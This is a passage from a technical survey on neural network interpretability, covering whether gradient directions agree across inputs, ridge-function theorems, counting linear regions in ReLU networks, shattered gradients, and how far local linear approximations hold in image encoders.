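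Other models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could decode the count well from the object tokens in the final layer, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map could recover a word's category and whether the directions it found could control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy was often reasonable but the intervention had little effect. Researchers therefore have to check, for each model and layer, whether the network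 uses the direction along which a concept can be decoded.

A constant gradient can also track the wrong concept. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender as well. A network's own readout could have the same flaw. Let x₁ be 1 for French and −1 for English, let x₂ be 1 for a text about a man and −1 for one about a woman, and suppose the two agree on 90 per cent of texts. The readout f = x₂ has the gradient (0, 1) at every input, so its consistency score is perfect, and its sign matches the language 90 per cent of the time. Translating a text without changing its subject would reveal the error, because f would stay the same.

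### "So the gradient points the same way everywhere"

Suppose the network reads the concept along a single direction w. An exact result about the gradient then follows, provided the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

**Theorem.** Let f be differentiable on an open convex set, and let w be a non-zero vector. The gradient of f is a multiple of w at every point if and only if f(x) = g(w·x) for some function g of a single number.

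Functions of this form are *ridge functions*, which are constant on each slice where w·x has a fixed value (*A note on the problem of straight-line interpolation by ridge functions*, 2024).

*Proof.* If f(x) = g(w·x), then moving x at right angles to w leaves f unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component at right angles to w, so it is a multiple of w.

For the other direction, suppose every gradient is a multiple of w, and take two points x and y with w·x = w·y. Because the set is convex, it contains the segment p(t) = x + t(y − x) for t from 0 to 1. Along this segment, f changes at the rate

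∇f(p(t)) · (y − x),

which is a multiple of w·(y − x), and that is zero. So f(x) = f(y). The value of f therefore depends only on w·x, and g(c) is the value that f takes wherever w·x = c. ∎

A ReLU network has no gradient on the borders between regions, and a segment might run along a border. Shifting the segment very slightly makes it cross the borders instead. Along the shifted segment, f is constant within each region and continuous at the crossings, so it has the same value at both ends. Letting the shift shrink to zero gives f(x) = f(y) again.

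The theorem shows that every gradient lies on one line. This is not enough for the argument, because the gradients can still point in opposite directions along that line, as they do for |x₁|. They all point the same way only if g always rises or always falls, and they also have the same length only if f is affine.

### Why convexity matters

*Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general theorem, in which a nonlinear function of x can replace w·x. The theorem requires that any two points of a slice be connected by a smooth path within the slice. Convexity guarantees this for flat slices. Without a condition like this, the theorem is false, because a slice can consist of separate pieces and f can take a different value on each.

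The gradient can point along w throughout a set even when f is not a function of position along w. Suppose the set is a horseshoe in the plane, with two vertical legs that meet below height 1, and w points straight up. Let f equal the height everywhere except in the right leg above height 1, where it equals the height plus the square of the distance above 1. The gradient points straight up at every point of the horseshoe, so all the direction scores are perfect. But at height 2, f is 2 in the left leg and 3 in the right, so f is not a function of height. The proof fails here because the straight segment from one leg to the other leaves the set.

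Activation space as a whole is convex, but researchers only measure gradients where they have data, and data often form clusters. Consider

f(x) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 1).

The function f equals x₁ where x₂ is below 0 and x₁ + 1 where x₂ is above 1. Its gradient is (1, 0) in both regions and differs only in the strip between them. If one cluster of inputs lies below the strip and another lies above it, every measured gradient is identical, but a threshold on x₁ that matches f in one cluster is off by 1 in the other. So even when all the gradients agree, a single probe with one constant term may not be able to replace the readout.

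Real gradients never agree perfectly, so an approximate version of the theorem is more useful in practice. For a vector w of length 1, Bigoni and colleagues' result implies that the best function of w·x predicts f with a mean squared error of at most

K · E‖∇f − (w·∇f)w‖².

The expectation is the mean squared length of the gradient's component orthogonal to w. If w is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix of the raw gradients, this equals the sum of all the other eigenvalues. The constant K depends on the data distribution. For a standard normal distribution K is 1, so if the top eigenvalue's share of the total is 0.9, the error is at most a tenth of the gradient's mean squared length. For the two clusters on either side of the strip, no finite K works because the expectation is zero while the error is positive.

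### Products of linear features

The argument also assumes that a readout uses only one concept. Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose a layer linearly represents two quantities, a = u·x and b = v·x. If the readout is their product, f = ab, its gradient is

∇f = bu + av.

At (a, b) = (1, 1) the gradient is u + v. At (1, −1) it is −u + v, which is perpendicular to the first. At (−1, −1) it is −u − v, the opposite of the first.

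Whether a sentence about a city's location is true can depend on the product of two features. Let a be 1 if the city is in the country that the sentence mentions and −1 if it isn't, and let b be −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise. Then ab is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. If all four combinations of a and b are equally common, the unit gradients of ab cancel out, so their mean has length 0. The mean pairwise cosine of the four gradients is −1/3, even though the representations of a and b are perfectly linear.

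The eigenvalues are more informative here. The first two shares are 0.5 each and the rest are zero, because every gradient lies in the plane of u and v. More generally, *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a differentiable function f on the whole space, the gradient stays within a fixed k-dimensional subspace if and only if f(x) = g(Ax) for a matrix A with k independent rows. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017) relates this to the second-moment matrix, which sends a vector to zero exactly when f is constant along that vector. If a readout's direction scores are poor but a few eigenvalues account for nearly all of the total, the readout may be combining a few linear features. That explanation is much less plausible if the eigenvalues spread over hundreds of dimensions.

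The product ab is not a linear function of a and b, and across the four combinations it is uncorrelated with either. But the layer might also have a third coordinate, c, that already stores the product, perhaps because an earlier layer computed it. A probe on c would then read the truth of the sentence perfectly. If the later layers recompute ab from a and b instead of using c, the readout's gradient still varies as before. The low score would accurately reflect how the network computes the answer, but would wrongly suggest that the layer doesn't represent the answer linearly.

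### Concepts on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle, with the days in calendar order, in the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To rule out a circle that is really two separate features, they define a feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or not active together. A circle does not split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

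If θ is the angle around a circle of radius r, then

∇θ = (−sin θ, cos θ) / r,

which points along the circle and turns with it. For seven evenly spaced days, the unit gradients add up to zero, and the mean pairwise cosine is −1/6. But not every readout on the circle behaves this way. If the logit for "Monday" is the dot product of x with Monday's position, its gradient is that position at every input. The same representation gives a perfect score for "how strongly does this indicate Monday?" and the worst possible mean for "how far through the week is it?".

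The formula for ∇θ describes an ideal circle, but the network responds less smoothly to movement around it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 had seven minima, one at each day. A gradient taken at Monday would therefore underestimate the effect of moving all the way to Tuesday. Steering at layer 28 instead changed the output more smoothly.

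Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's position slightly towards the previous day, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but phrases about weather and mood moved the days about as far. To test whether the shifts matter to the model, they moved the activations halfway to the next day. This changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by about a minute at most, while steps of the same size off the circle changed it by more than an hour. They conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. The step-like pattern comes partly from the logits for the weekday names, although some of it remained after they excluded those logits.

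They also replaced the final weekday in thousands of web excerpts with each of the other six. Differences in the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together without changing their arrangement. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. So in this layer, the encoding directions from one day to another are fairly stable across contexts, but the starting point moves. As with the two clusters with equal gradients, agreement between directions does not determine the constant term.

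### When one linear operator works across several regions

Comparing gradients tests whether a single direction works everywhere. Some applications need only a single matrix, which can act differently on different parts of activation space. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, asks when one matrix applied to a network's features can reproduce a change to its input, such as rotating the colours of an image.

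Let x now be the input, let φ(x) be the features, and let T be a linear change to the input. The goal is a fixed matrix K with Kφ(x) = φ(Tx). In a ReLU network, φ(x) = Aᵣx + bᵣ throughout region r. If x starts in region r and Tx lands in region s, then K has to satisfy

K(Aᵣx + bᵣ) = AₛTx + bₛ.

Both sides are affine in x. If the inputs that make this move fill a patch of the space, the two sides agree on all of them exactly when their coefficients match:

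KAᵣ = AₛT and Kbᵣ = bₛ.

Under Sun's criterion, a single operator exists if and only if one K solves these equations for every pair of regions that the inputs fall in.

A transformation T of the input can act linearly on the features, meaning that φ(Tx) = Kφ(x) for one fixed matrix K, even when the Jacobians of φ at x and Tx differ. For example, let x be a single number with features ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let T flip its sign. T moves every non-zero input to the other region, where the Jacobian is perpendicular to the original one, but the matrix that swaps the two features satisfies the equation exactly. Matching Jacobians also do not guarantee that such a K exists. Let φ(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and let T double x₁ and triple x₂. T never switches a unit on or off, so the Jacobians at x and Tx are the same. But K must be 2 where only the first unit is on and 3 where only the second is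 on, so no single K works.

Agreement between Jacobians is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fixed linear operator to exist. To see that it is not sufficient, suppose φ(x) = x₁ and T swaps x₁ with x₂. The Jacobian of φ is (1, 0) everywhere, but the feature value after the swap is x₂, which cannot be computed from x₁.

Representing a change by a fixed added vector is more restrictive than representing it by a matrix. Suppose the change adds a vector d to the input. For inputs that stay in region r, the features change by Aᵣd. A single vector can therefore reproduce the change only if Aᵣd is the same in every such region, though the Jacobians Aᵣ can still differ.

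Sun compared the criterion's components with measurements in ResNet-50, an image classifier, at three depths and for two changes, hue rotation and heat diffusion (a form of blurring). Each of the six cases was scored by how well the best operator reproduced the effect of the real change. The score had no significant correlation with the number of units that switched (+0.49), and a correlation of −0.83 with the share of the change in features that came from switching units. With six data points, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the theory that a border matters if its two sides need different operators, which is not the case for many borders.

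### Evidence for and against each version of the hypothesis

If the gradient's direction varies across inputs, the readout cannot be an increasing function of a single projection w·x throughout a convex set containing those inputs. But that condition is stronger than any of the three readings of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) that Park and colleagues distinguish.

Under the *measurement* reading, linear representation means that a linear probe can recover the concept. A high consistency score supports this if the readout also tracks the concept accurately on the same data and the data don't fall into clusters where the readout has different constant terms. The mean gradient is then a reasonable probe. A low score doesn't refute the measurement reading, because the layer may contain a linear copy of the concept that this readout doesn't use.

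Under the *intervention* reading, adding one vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. A small step along a vector raises the readout at every input exactly when the vector has a positive dot product with every gradient. Such a vector can exist even when the mean pairwise cosine is zero. If 100 gradients are all perpendicular to one another, the sum of their unit vectors has a positive dot product with each, and a step along it raises the readout at 10 per cent of the best possible rate at every input. But if one gradient is the exact opposite of another, as in the product example, no vector works for both. A low score is therefore a reason to expect weak steering, but raising the readout everywhere is impossible only if two or more gradients can cancel out when given positive weights. A high score guarantees a small effect in the right direction at most inputs, but guarantees nothing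 for large steps. Checking for side effects on other concepts requires the gradients of other readouts as well.

Neither result is direct evidence for the *subspace* reading, in which the activations move along one line when the concept changes. Gradients are decoding directions, and Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert decoding directions into encoding directions consistently across all coordinate systems without extra structure, such as an inner product. Testing this reading requires changing the concept in the input and comparing the resulting shifts in the activations.

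A single nonlinear feature would refute the strong LRH, but a low score for one readout does not establish that such a feature exists. The readout may combine several linear features, and the network may not compute that combination until a later layer. For example, truth could be a product of two features at layer 10 and a single direction at layer 15. A low score cannot refute the weak LRH, because no single counterexample can. A high score, together with an intervention that changes the output as expected, is one more example supporting the weak LRH at the layer tested.

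## Counting linear regions and what the count misses

In a ReLU network, the gradient can change only at a border between linear regions. A network with more regions doesn't necessarily have less consistent decoding directions, because the count includes every region, even if its gradient barely differs from its neighbors'. Researchers also started counting regions for reasons other than measuring consistency.

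### Why researchers counted regions

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) compares deep and shallow networks with the same number of units to explain why deep ones do better. The comparison fixes the number of units because a network with one hidden layer can already approximate any continuous function closely if it has enough of them. The paper proves that, as networks grow, deep ones can compute functions with far more linear pieces than shallow ones of equal size. The maximum number of linear regions then became a standard measure of *expressivity*, the range of functions a network can compute.

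For one hidden layer, the maximum has an exact formula. Each of the n units contributes one flat border, and n such borders divide a space with n₀ dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For L hidden layers of n units each, with n at least n₀, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the maximum is at least

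⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)],

where ⌊n/n₀⌋ is n/n₀ rounded down.

With two inputs and eight hidden units, a single layer can produce at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions, while two layers of four can produce at least 2² × (1 + 4 + 6) = 44. The 2013 bound, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives it, guarantees only 22 for the same two-layer network, too few to show any advantage over a single layer at this size. Adding a third layer of four raises the newer bound from 44 to 176, while a single layer of twelve can produce at most 79.

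*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) points out that depth has this advantage only if the network has more units than inputs. Otherwise, a single layer of n units can already reach 2ⁿ regions, one for every possible activation pattern, which is the maximum for any network with n units.

Montúfar and colleagues get their bound by using the early layers to fold the input space. In one dimension, the function

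ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) − …

rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises again, and so on. The inputs 0.3, 1.7 and 2.3 all give 0.3, so the later layers treat them identically. Every fold therefore makes another copy of whatever regions the later layers create.

The copies are mirror images, so folding adds many regions but few new gradients. The zigzag's slope alternates between 1 and −1 no matter how many folds it has. In the three-layer example, folding can only flip the signs of the gradient's two entries and rescale both equally. The last layer has 11 gradients, each with at most four sign combinations, so the 176 regions have at most 44 gradient directions.

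### Ordinary networks have far fewer regions

Reaching these maxima requires carefully chosen weights. Telgarsky's well-known construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, and most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a high count persists under any sufficiently small change to the weights, because every region has some volume. Both are right, because a change may need to be very small to preserve the count.

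A unit creates a border only where its pre-activation, the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU, crosses zero. To create many borders along one line, the pre-activation has to cross zero many times, which requires gradients that are either large or precisely coordinated. With random weights, a typical unit's pre-activation crosses zero only a few times, whichever layer the unit is in. The number of regions along a line should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of units.

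In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extend this to higher dimensions. For N units with random weights, and with mild conditions on the gradients and biases, they prove that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^n₀ / n₀!,

where T is a constant that depends on those conditions. This holds when N is at least n₀, and the number of layers does not appear in it.

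One of their test networks had two inputs and three layers of 32 units. Their rule of thumb, N²/2, predicts 4,608 regions. A single layer of 96 units would have at most 4,657, so under this rule, arranging the units in three layers makes almost no difference to the number of regions. The Montúfar bound implies that some choice of weights would give the three-layer network at least 34.7 million regions, about 7,500 times as many as the rule predicts.

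These results are about random weights, and training could in principle increase the count enormously. To encourage an increase, Hanin and Rolnick trained the network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose only by a small constant factor, and training failed when there were too many points to memorise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the count fell early in training and then returned to about its starting value. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of these experiments. All the networks were small and fully connected, so evidence about large image networks has to come from other methods of counting.

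### How to count regions

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions they compare, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one linear region. A network has one linear region exactly when its Jacobian is the same everywhere, so there is no efficient general test for perfect consistency over the whole input space either.

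Regions can still be counted exactly in small cases. Hanin and Rolnick count them on two-dimensional slices of the input space by adding the units one at a time. They keep a list of polygons, and each new unit splits any polygon where the unit's pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others. The count is exact on the slice but doesn't cover the rest of the space. The same procedure works in more dimensions, but the number of regions grows roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the dimension. Serra and colleagues developed the first exact method based on mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation in which some variables, here the on/off states of units, must be whole numbers.

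More recent tools can enumerate more regions. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) reports enumerating over a hundred million regions for networks trained on part of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The implementation handles only networks whose first layer is no wider than the input.

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, enumerate the regions inside a bounded box as follows:

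1. Find the first-layer units whose borders cross the box.
2. Starting from any point in the box, work out the piece that contains it.
3. Cross each face of that piece into the neighbouring piece, and repeat until no new pieces turn up.
4. Do the same for the next layer inside every piece.

Each step uses linear programming to determine exactly whether a border crosses a piece. Wei and colleagues prove that the search finds every full-dimensional piece, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a single layer of 64 units, they found 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. In the worst case, the running time grows as the width raised to the power of the input dimension times the depth. For image classifiers, they looked at two randomly chosen input dimensions at a time.

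Wei and colleagues define a region by its affine function, but their algorithm counts activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues suggest fixing a similar algorithm by merging two full-dimensional pieces if they have the same affine function and meet along a whole face, not just at a corner.

For larger networks, researchers usually count regions along a line. The simplest method records the activation pattern at equally spaced points and counts the distinct patterns. A region shorter than the spacing can fall between two points and be missed, and a finer spacing takes more computation. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) avoids choosing a spacing by solving for the next border directly.

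Suppose the line starts at x and runs in direction d. Until it reaches a border, every pre-activation changes at a constant rate. A unit with pre-activation z and rate of change r will therefore cross zero at

t = −z / r.

The next border is at the smallest positive t among all the units in the network. The algorithm moves there, updates the activation pattern and solves again. In the four-wedge network from the first section, the path from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 1) has d = (−1.5, 0). Unit 1 starts at 1 and unit 2 at 2, and both fall at a rate of 1.5, so they would reach zero at t = 2/3 and t = 4/3. The path crosses the vertical axis at t = 2/3 and ends at t = 1, before the second crossing, so it passes through two regions.

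Finding each border takes about one forward pass (one run of the network on an input), which is feasible, but the total can be large. In one of Gamba and colleagues' image networks, a path crossed about 78,000 regions on average, so following it took roughly as many forward passes as training the network. For numerical stability, the algorithm ignores crossings closer than a small threshold, so it can skip very short regions. About 2 per cent of the regions it found were at or below that threshold. Like any method that follows a line, it cannot measure how far a region extends to either side.

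### Many regions can agree and two can disagree

Even a perfect count doesn't show whether the gradients agree. Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.001 × [ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + … + ReLU(x − 99)]

on the interval from 0 to 100. It has 100 linear regions, and its slope increases by 0.001 at each border, from 1 to 1.099. All the slopes are positive, so the mean pairwise cosine is 1. The function |x| on the interval from −50 to 50 has only two regions, but their slopes are −1 and 1, so the cosine between them is −1. Anyone who used the region count as a measure of inconsistency would rank these two functions the wrong way round.

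Gamba and colleagues proposed a measure that ranks them correctly. Their *absolute deviation* compares the network's output along a path with a straight line between its values at the two ends. It is the total area between the two,

∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

where a is the straight line. For the function with 100 slopes the area is about 83, and for |x| it is 2,500. The integral takes account of how long each region is and how much the slope changes, and a border where almost nothing changes adds almost nothing.

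Absolute deviation is still not a measure of directional agreement. A function whose slope goes from 1 to 3 has a positive deviation, although its gradient never changes direction. The reverse can also happen, because the measure depends only on values along the path. Let

f(x) = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − e),

where e is a small positive number, and follow the x₁ axis from left to right. The gradient starts as (1, 0), becomes (2, 1) for a distance e, and then becomes (1, 2). It has turned by 63 degrees, but the slope along the path is 1 before and after, so the deviation can be as small as one likes. To detect the turn, one has to compare the gradients themselves, as Zhang and Wu did with cosines between neighbouring regions.

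### Region counts and absolute deviation in image networks

Gamba and colleagues compared the two measures in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and VGG8, an older design without connections that skip layers. Each path was a loop of straight lines that started at a training image and passed through copies of it shifted by four pixels in different directions. For each of 1,024 loops, they counted the regions, computed the absolute deviation of each logit, and took the length of the vector formed by the ten deviations.

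The two measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 across different training conditions. Gamba and colleagues also gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels, so that a network had to learn a more irregular function, and checked whether each measure rose. The absolute deviation rose on practically every loop in both networks, but the region count rose on 95 per cent of loops in ResNet18 and on practically none in VGG8. Training without data augmentation (shifted and mirrored copies of the images) should also make a network less smooth. It raised the deviation on practically every loop, but it raised the count on 66 per cent of loops in VGG8 and only 3 per cent in ResNet18.

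In their most informative experiment, they trained ResNet18s of eight widths, from 1 to the standard 64, on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noisy labels, and averaged the results over three runs. This setting produces *double descent*, in which the test error falls as the networks get wider, then rises until they are just large enough to fit every training label, and then falls again. The peak came at width 16.

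The number of regions increased steadily with width, but the absolute deviation followed the test error. It was low for the narrowest networks, which could not fit the noisy labels, highest at width 16, and lower again in the wider networks, which also fitted every label. So although the widest networks had the most regions, their output along the loops was closer to straight than at width 16. Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more similar as networks grow past that width.

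That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Doubling every logit doubles the absolute deviation without changing any prediction or the cosine between any two gradients, so part of the peak at width 16 could come from larger logits. The networks also had no batch normalisation, data augmentation or weight decay, all of which are common in practice. The region count's failure does not depend on these details, since the count rose steadily while both the test error and the deviation fell.

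### The density of borders near the data

A count over the whole input space includes many regions that no realistic input ever reaches. Patel and Montúfar measure the density of borders near the data instead. Their *local complexity* starts by adding a little random noise to every bias, which shifts the borders slightly. It is then the expected area of border per unit of volume around a data point, averaged over the data. They prove that this is approximately

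the sum over units i of E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))],

where zᵢ(x) is the unit's pre-activation before the bias and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy bias. The sum includes a unit only at inputs where a chain of active units connects it to the output. Switching a unit that has no effect on the output therefore adds nothing. The formula needs only gradients at sampled inputs, so it works in high dimensions where no one could list the regions.

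Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST digits. Late in training, local complexity and average gradient length dropped together, and the network became harder to fool with small adversarial changes to the image. They prove that low local complexity limits the average gradient length, although they found more complicated behaviour in other settings. They also prove that low-rank Jacobians in the hidden layers keep local complexity low. A low-rank Jacobian confines the gradient at each input to a few dimensions, but those dimensions can differ between inputs.

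None of this measures whether gradients point the same way across regions. When unit i switches on, the readout's gradient changes by ∇zᵢ multiplied by the derivative of the readout with respect to that unit's output. Local complexity includes the length of ∇zᵢ but not that derivative, so a unit that barely affects the readout can add as much to local complexity as a unit that dominates the readout.

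### What a count can contribute

Counting borders still helps determine how often a gradient can change. Two inputs in the same region always have the same gradient, so a high consistency score is more informative when reported with the share of pairs that lie in the same region.

The linear prediction is exact for any step shorter than the distance to the nearest border. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance at 10,000 points for networks training on MNIST. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 0.0004 to 0.0015 in input units. The departure scale, the distance at which the linear prediction's error exceeds a set tolerance, cannot be smaller than the distance to the border, but it can be far larger if the gradient changes little there.

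The count is more informative when combined with the size of the turn at each border. A direction that turns one degree at each of 180 borders reverses only if all the turns go the same way. If the turns are in random directions in a high-dimensional space, the expected cosine between the first and last directions is (cos 1°)¹⁸⁰, or about 0.973, which corresponds to an angle of only 13 degrees. One can tell these cases apart with the algorithm of Gamba and colleagues, which finds the activation pattern of every region on the path and the points where the path enters and leaves it. One can compute the gradient from each pattern and use the entry and exit points to find the share of the path over which that gradient holds.

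## How far a local direction holds in image networks

A gradient taken at one image can remain useful elsewhere in two ways. It may stay accurate as the image changes slightly (*local validity*), or it may point the same way as gradients at unrelated images (*agreement across a dataset*). Neither property implies the other. For example, the gradient of |x| at x = 50 is exact for any step shorter than 50, but it is the opposite of the gradient at x = −50. The slope of x + 0.01 sin(200x) swings from 3 to −1 within a distance of about 0.016, so a local gradient soon becomes inaccurate, yet the line y = x, which has the function's average slope, is never off by more than 0.01.

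Most measurements in image networks concern local validity.

### Gradients in neighbouring regions

Zhang and Wu made an early direct measurement on a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, trained on MNIST. They took random steps of up to 0.2 from 1,000 test digits and, in each new region they reached, compared the gradient of the difference between the top two logits with the gradient at the original digit. They describe the agreement as high, but they published histograms of the cosines between the gradients without an average. Batch normalisation, which centres and rescales each unit's input over a batch of images, lowered the cosines slightly. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, except that dropout (switching units off at random during training) also lowered the cosines.

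The steps were short. Pixels ran from −1 to 1, so the cube of all possible images has a diagonal of 56, and a step of 0.2 changes a typical pixel by about 0.9 gray levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The steps were also at right angles to every logit's gradient at the starting digit, so they initially changed no logit. High agreement in those directions doesn't show what happens along the gradient.

Another of their measurements suggests that the regions are long and thin. Within each digit's own region, they searched for the point that the network would most confidently assign to each class. The farthest of these points was on average 24 to 26 from the digit in networks without batch normalisation, almost half the cube's diagonal, and 8 to 15 in networks with it. The network's affine function therefore holds exactly over a long distance in a few directions, even though random steps of 0.2 keep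 entering new regions.

Crossing a border may change the gradient very little, depending on which layer the switching unit is in, so a short path can cross many borders and miss the few where the gradient changes most. Kim and Kim prove that, in large networks with random weights, the biggest changes come from units in the narrowest layer. They also checked a trained MNIST network with four hidden layers, the last of which had 50 units. On straight paths from 4s to 9s, units in that layer caused only 7 per cent of the border crossings. The slope changed by 10.9 on average at those crossings, against 2.0 to 4.7 for the other layers, so those crossings accounted for about a quarter of the total change.

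### Shattered gradients

Gradients at nearby inputs tend to agree less in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost uncorrelated.

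Their explanation counts paths through the network. A path picks one unit from each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The gradient at an input is the sum of the weights of all paths whose units are on. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of each layer's units are on for any given input, and a quarter are on for both inputs of a pair. Then only half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, the share of common paths halves at every layer, and the correlation after L layers is

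1/2ᴸ,

or about 0.001 after ten layers.

That assumption describes unrelated inputs, but the same calculation works for nearby ones. If a fraction q of the active units in each layer stay active, the correlation after L layers is qᴸ. With q = 0.99, this is 0.97 after three layers and 0.61 after fifty. A network with three hidden layers, like Zhang and Wu's, is therefore a favourable case for finding a consistent direction.

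*Skip connections* slow the decay. A residual network, or ResNet, adds each layer's input to its output, so a path can go around a layer as well as through it. The path around is the same for both inputs, so it adds 1 to the gradient's variance and 1 to its covariance between the two inputs. The path through adds 1 to the variance but only 1/2 to the covariance. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by 1.5/2, which gives (3/4)ᴸ after L layers. This shrinks much more slowly than 1/2ᴸ, but it still falls below one in a million after fifty layers.

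Adding batch normalisation to the ResNet makes a larger difference. The running sum grows as layers add to it, and normalisation divides by its size before each new layer, so layer l contributes only about 1/l as much gradient variance as the skip connection around it. Layer l therefore multiplies the correlation by roughly 1 − 1/(2l), which leaves a correlation of order 1/√L after L layers. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a constant β below 1 keeps the correlation higher still. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1.

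In a plain network, batch normalisation instead makes gradients agree less. Without it, most units in the late layers of a deep network are either on for every input, and so act linearly, or off for every input, and so contribute nothing. Gradients therefore agree more than the estimate of 1/2ᴸ suggests. Normalisation turns most units on for about half of the inputs. This may be why it lowered agreement in Zhang and Wu's networks, which had no skip connections.

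All of this theory is about untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as a network trains, and left its effect on training as an open problem.

### Measuring the departure scale

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured local validity in large trained encoders. An image encoder turns an image x into an *embedding* Φ(x), a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. They moved the image a distance η in a direction u of length 1 and compared the embedding's actual response,

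Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x),

with the linear prediction ηJ(x)u. For each image, two scores summarise the comparison over many directions:

- The *size ratio* is the mean squared length of the response divided by the mean squared length of the prediction.
- The *mean cosine* is the average cosine of the angle between the response and the prediction.

Both scores approach 1 as the step shrinks. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the departure scale is the smallest η at which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the mean cosine falls below 0.9. Because the ratio uses squares, this tolerance allows an error of about 5 per cent in length, but it allows an angle of about 26 degrees.

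The experiment used 1,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with one image per class and 2,048 random directions per image. The directions came in opposite pairs to cancel the first-order effect of curvature on the size ratio, which would otherwise make the linear range look too short. In a check on artificial encoders with known departure scales, the method found no departure in a linear encoder and came within 2 per cent of the correct scale for every image in two nonlinear ones.

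The table gives median departure scales in gray levels, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. The last column is for the leading singular direction, which the Jacobian amplifies most.

| Encoder | Trained on | Random, 10% tolerance | Random, 50% tolerance | Leading direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | at most 0.007 |
| ConvNeXt-T | labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
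| ViT-S/16 | labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | at most 0.007 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | images alone | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | images and text | 0.05 | 0.17 | at most 0.007 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 0.17 | 0.60 | at most 0.007 |

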